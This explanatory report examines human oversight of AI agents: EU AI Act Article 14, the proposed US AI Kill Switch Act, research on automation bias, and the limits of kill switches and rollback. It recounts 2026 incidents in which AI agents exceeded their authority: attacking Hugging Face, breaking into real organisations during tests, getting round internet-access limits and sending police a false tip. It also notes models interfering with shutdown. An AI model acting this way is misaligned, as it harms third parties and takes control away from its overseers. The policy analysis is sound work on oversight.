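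Deployers may have to carry out the oversight measures that providers design, although Gardhouse and colleagues argue that they need not. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which implies that they will implement them. But the act is vague about how closely anyone must watch. Unless the instructions required more, a deployer could appoint a well-qualified overseer who looked at the records once a month.

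Article 26 would also cause difficulty for a company with no human members. If the company used a high-risk system, it would have to find a human overseer with authority over that system. But if the agent ran the company, it would hire the overseer and could presumably dismiss her.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems in products such as medical devices and machinery, the article applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Companies therefore had no duty under Article 14 during the incidents of summer 2026.

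### Whether it would cover a company run by AI

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in the act. Neither subtitling nor copper trading is among them, so Captioner's main business is outside the high-risk rules. If the rules did apply, Captioner could not avoid them by registering in Delaware, because the act also covers companies outside the EU when people use their system's output inside it.

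The boundary of the high-risk category is strange in finance. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classifies an AI system that scores people for consumer loans or mortgages as high-risk. It excludes one that decides how much a broker's client may borrow against his shares, because the Commission does not regard such credit as essential. An AI-run lender that dealt only with companies would also fall outside the credit category, which concerns the creditworthiness of individuals. In insurance, a system that prices life policies is covered, while one that handles health claims may not be.

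The infrastructure category is similarly narrow. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, because it has a direct safety function. The agent that spoiled Frostline's vaccines would probably fall outside the category, which covers things like road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

The classification depends on what a system decides about, and hardly at all on how independently it acts. An agent can therefore run an entire company without supervision and remain outside Article 14, while a program that sorts job applications for a human manager is covered. Captioner could come under Article 14 by accident if its agent began recruiting freelancers to correct subtitles and ranking them by performance, because managing workers is on the list.

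Agents may also count as high-risk because most of them use general-purpose models. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the other documents suggest such uses are feasible. Captioner's agent might therefore come with a stop button because the seller's manual doesn't clearly exclude high-risk uses, even though Captioner only makes subtitles.

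Fines would have little effect on a firm of Captioner's size. For a small company, the act caps fines for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. If Captioner had a turnover of €50,000, the maximum would be €1,500. A regulator's power to order Captioner to stop using the system would matter more.

### The American bill for a kill switch

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover large developers, whatever their customers use the systems for. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

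These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running the system, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, and any "loss-of-control scenario".

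A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which protects the evidence and allows a restart if the order proves mistaken. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

Captioner's founder would have no duties under the bill. But if the agent ran on a large developer's hosted model, the developer would have to be able to suspend Captioner's account, and the government could order it to do so. A report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, says that models already running on independent servers are hard to shut down, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report proposes that the state should also be able to order shutdowns, and that independent experts should regularly test whether a model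 can resist being shut down. Neither Article 14 nor the federal bill expressly requires such a test.

Politicians disagree about who should control an AI kill switch. Senator John Kennedy wants the companies to control it, with no government in charge, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue* (2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains that it remains unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when.

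Lieu's bill answers the first two questions reasonably well. Its answer to the third is loose, because "loss of control" includes any case where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition might cover an agent that gave too many discounts. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the most absurd uses.

The bill also leaves a gap by excluding anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before Lieu introduced the bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that an agent attacking another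 company is no longer in one. It would be simpler to remove the exclusion for any test that affects outsiders.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It lapses on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a similar bill, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

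The power to stop an AI system is useful only if someone notices when to use it. In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency could use its human overseer to justify a bad algorithm and then blame that person when it failed. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight would work before they adopted an algorithm.

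Green wrote before companies began to use AI agents widely, but more recent experiments mostly support him. In one of the largest, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

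Article 14 relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias. A small trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), suggests that awareness is not enough. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed at least 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received correct advice.

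If the doctors had caught every error, the two groups should have scored about the same. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the overall gap. No group worked without the chatbot, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better without it.

Overseers may also lose the skills they need, or never acquire them. In a randomised experiment at Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer of a coding agent would use most.

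These experiments tested people who judged one recommendation at a time or learned a new tool, whereas somebody overseeing an agent has to follow a long series of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started intervening when something looked wrong. That may well be a better way to supervise, but it requires somebody to be watching, and the figures do not measure how many mistakes users missed.

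A regulator could measure how well an overseer catches harmful proposals. Airports test the people who screen luggage by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays. A company could similarly insert 20 harmful proposals a month among those its agent submits for approval and count how many the overseer blocks. It would also need to count the good proposals she blocks by mistake, because both kinds of error determine whether her veto is useful. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to show that a particular overseer does it well.

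### Why stopping or reversing an agent may not be enough

Gardhouse and colleagues give two reasons why the usual emergency tools work poorly for agents. Someone has to foresee what should trigger an automatic kill switch. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible once the agent has done something irreversible.

Suppose Captioner's founder, thinking of fraud and spam, programs the agent to stop if it spends more than £500 in a day or sends more than 100 emails in an hour. Neither limit would stop it from posting customers' videos, which costs nothing and requires no email. She could add a rule against uploading videos, but the agent has to upload finished ones to customers every day. A useful rule would have to distinguish permitted uploads from those that breach confidentiality, and if the founder had foreseen that problem, she would probably have instructed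 the agent properly.

A button that a person presses doesn't need a trigger, because she can respond to something nobody predicted, but she has to see it in time. If Captioner's agent takes 500 actions a day and the founder spends a minute checking each one, she will need more than eight hours a day and might as well make the subtitles herself. Gardhouse and colleagues make the more general point that companies use agents largely to avoid this kind of supervision.

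Rolling back an agent restores its software but does not undo its effects on the outside world. The founder can restore the agent to its 28 February version, but strangers will still have copies of the videos it posted on 2 March. According to FOX 13 Seattle, one of Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic could withdraw the tip but could not give detectives back any time they had spent on it.

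Stopping an agent can also do damage. If Frostline's agent has turned the cooling off, switching the agent off leaves the vaccines to spoil. Article 14's phrase "a safe state" should oblige a provider to decide in advance what the equipment does when the agent stops. A vaccine store, for example, might hold a fixed temperature until somebody arrives. There is no equally good answer for an agent that is halfway through paying 300 suppliers.

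In some experiments, AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the means of stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation.

The AI Kill Switch Act tells the Secretary to consider graduated measures, which are more promising than a single switch. They include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. Captioner's founder could disable the agent's ability to publish and let it continue writing subtitles. Graduated measures would also reduce the disruption that one security executive warned ITPro about, where businesses suddenly lose a model they depend on. A delay is better still for acts that nobody can reverse. If every public post were held for 24 hours, the founder would have a day to notice the first video, although she would have to check more often than once a month.

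### How long it took to stop the agents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly well-equipped companies notice when their agents do something wrong. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, and moved to contain them. OpenAI made this public the next day.

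OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and the victim knew of the attack before OpenAI did. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. At ten seconds per message or file, one person would have needed eight days without sleep to read them all.

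The delay may have happened partly because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack things. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the test prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation". An alarm that went off whenever an agent broke into a computer would have gone off constantly. The overseers needed one that went off only for real targets, not pretend ones, which is another case of the problem of foreseeing the right trigger.

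Anthropic had a similar problem for longer. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The first incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In one case, a model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

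OpenAI's next incidents led to a wider halt. By 25 September it had disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Hours later it paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) instead attributes the pause to an agent that got round limits on its internet access during training on 20 September.

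| Incident | When the agents acted | When it became public | What the developer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 16 July, though not whose agents they were until 21 July | The agents, from 20 July, and later some training for two weeks |
| Break-ins during security tests (Anthropic) | From April | 30 July | External security tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks |
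| Probing of government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | By 25 September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with outside tools |
| Agent that got round internet limits (OpenAI) | 20 September | By 25 September | The affected training run at first, then the same wider pause |

The developers ordered all these halts themselves, and no court or regulator is known to have ordered any. The companies did use their switches, which gives Senator Kennedy some support, but they also decided how long each pause lasted. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it said it would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards. Reuters reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably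 stayed within its authority in internal tests.

A government with the power to order a shutdown might not have acted sooner. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's proposal would shorten the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role a day after discovering it, so it would have met even the shortest of these deadlines, but none of them would have shortened the nine days before OpenAI made the discovery. To shorten that period, a law would have to require better monitoring or give victims a quick way to ask developers whether an attack came from their agents.

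Bill Gates has argued for continuous automated monitoring, saying a kill switch is "not enough", according to FOX 13 Seattle. Software could read 70,000 messages faster than a person, but it would also need to recognise what was wrong with them, and somebody would have to check the monitor for the same kinds of mistake.

These incidents do not show how hard it would be to stop an organisation run by AI. The agents did not own companies, and they belonged to laboratories that could stop them. Once OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it could switch them off itself. The tests had also encouraged some of the agents to attack, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent that sells subtitles would do anything similar.

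The delays might easily be longer in an ordinary business. Hugging Face and OpenAI employ security specialists. Captioner has only its founder, who checks the records once a month and would learn of a break-in only if the agent had recorded it.
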